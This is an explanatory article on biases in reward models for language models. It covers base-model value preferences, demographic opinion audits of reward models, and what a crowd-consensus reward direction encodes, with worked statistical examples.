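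Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever, as it should if the scores reflect values. One developer trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom". The pretrained models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words, before any preference training.

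The researchers then trained their own reward models on identical data, changing only the base model. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. On another dataset, the two needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to come close together. Even then, a gap remained between those two and models built on Qwen, a family from Alibaba.

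A likely reason is that training changes the reward mainly where the comparisons distinguish between responses. Few annotators compare "Love" with "Freedom", so the base model's preference between them can remain after training. But one-word answers are an unusual test. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work that found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, but neither set of results measures how the bias affects ordinary paragraphs. The tests show that the base models differ, but not which is closer to what people want.

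Other studies compare models' opinions with those of demographic groups. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) turned Pew Research Center surveys into OpinionQA, a test for language models. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) applied a version of OpinionQA to seven open reward models, mostly using data gathered in the third quarter of 2024.

The audit converts a reward model's scores for all the answers to a survey question into shares that add up to 1. It then measures how closely these shares match a group's actual answers, with 1 being a perfect match. The overall match with people depended mainly on the model, with scores ranging from 0.73 to 0.93 on PRISM data. But the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was largely similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. People from the American South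 and people with less formal education ranked near the top, and groups with more extreme political views ranked lower.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the reward models favour Southerners' opinions, because a model that scores every answer equally will appear closest to whichever groups are most divided. With three ordered answers, such a model gets 0.97 for a group split 30–40–30 and about 0.63 for one split 80–15–5. The same effect could explain why groups with strong views ranked lower. Comparing each reward model with one that scores every answer equally would show how much of the pattern this effect accounts for.

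Elle also tested whether describing a demographic group in the prompt would move the reward model towards that group's opinions. Three ways of describing the group had only small effects, and the models often matched the group better without the description.

### What the shared direction encodes

To examine a consensus directly, Eldagla and colleagues tested what the shared direction in their Community Alignment model rewards. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write pairs of responses that differed in one named concept, such as confidence. They averaged the differences between the paired responses' embeddings to get a direction for that concept, then measured its *cosine* with the shared direction. The cosine is 1 if the two directions point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016.

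The shared direction was related to seven of eleven concepts more strongly than chance would explain. It pointed towards confidence, helpfulness, fluency, diversity, formatting and factuality, and away from repetition. It had no clear alignment with safety, values, creativity or sycophancy, though safety and values narrowly missed the threshold.

These labels seem to describe the quality and style of a response more than a moral or political outlook. Several of the concept directions nearly coincide, so the seven labels aren't separate findings. By the researchers' measure of overlap, the eleven concepts amount to about three and a half independent ones. All the cosines were below 0.08.

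The labels also depend on which model wrote the examples. Two models wrote examples for six concepts from identical prompts, and the two resulting directions for each concept had an average cosine of 0.67. For repetition, the cosine was −0.25, meaning the directions were partly opposed, even though both sets of examples looked correct. With the second model's examples, diversity was no longer distinguishable from chance. "The crowd dislikes repetition" is therefore a claim about repetition as one model's examples define it, and its sign could change with another model's examples.

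The shared direction ranked responses similarly to the pretrained reward model's scoring direction, or *head*. Their scores had correlations of 0.63 on PRISM and 0.75 on Community Alignment. This suggests that the crowd's consensus is related to the scores the reward model already gave, even though the two directions were nearly at a right angle, with cosines of 0.012 and 0.055.

Two directions can be at right angles and still produce highly correlated scores, because embeddings vary much more along some dimensions than others. Suppose responses have two uncorrelated features, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. One direction adds the features, and the other subtracts the second from the first. These directions are at right angles, but their scores have a correlation of 0.98 because the first feature accounts for most of the variation in both.

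For the same reason, a small overlap with the head can matter a lot. Eldagla and colleagues removed the head's component from the shared direction and tested what was left.

| Direction | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained head | 59.0% | 63.6% |
| Shared direction | 63.3% | 70.5% |
| Shared direction without the head's component | 62.9% | 66.3% |

The paper's conclusion that the gain in accuracy doesn't come from the head holds on PRISM. On Community Alignment, however, removing the head's component from the shared direction eliminated about 60% of that direction's advantage, even though it shortened the direction by less than 0.2%. These results come from a single split of the data, but they suggest that the Community Alignment consensus combines new information from the raters with preferences the reward model had before it saw their comparisons.

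The consensus also varies between datasets, as the PRISM direction's poor accuracy on Community Alignment suggested. Scores from the two datasets' directions correlated at 0.61, compared with 0.92 for directions fitted to two halves of the Community Alignment users. All the fits used one Llama-based reward model, so we don't know whether the same comparisons would produce a different consensus on Gemma.

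### People who gave no comparisons

Most chatbot users will never contribute answers to such a dataset, so they get the consensus or, in the PRISM-X model that Kirk and colleagues trained, the generic embedding.

How well the consensus serves people who didn't rate responses depends on how closely they resemble the raters. Suppose raters' liking for detailed answers has a mean of 3.5 and a variance of 1. Predicting 3.5 for everyone gives an average squared error of 1 among people like the raters. If non-raters have the same variance but a mean of 2.5, the same prediction gives them an average squared error of 2. The developer won't see this larger error in the held-out accuracy, because raters also supplied all the test comparisons.

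Eldagla and colleagues' results on new users don't show how well the consensus serves people who have never rated anything, because those new users were also paid annotators who had each supplied at least 50 comparisons. To find out, a developer could invite a random sample of users who have never rated anything to make a few comparisons, and report the consensus's accuracy for them separately. Some would decline, and the developer would still know little about their preferences.
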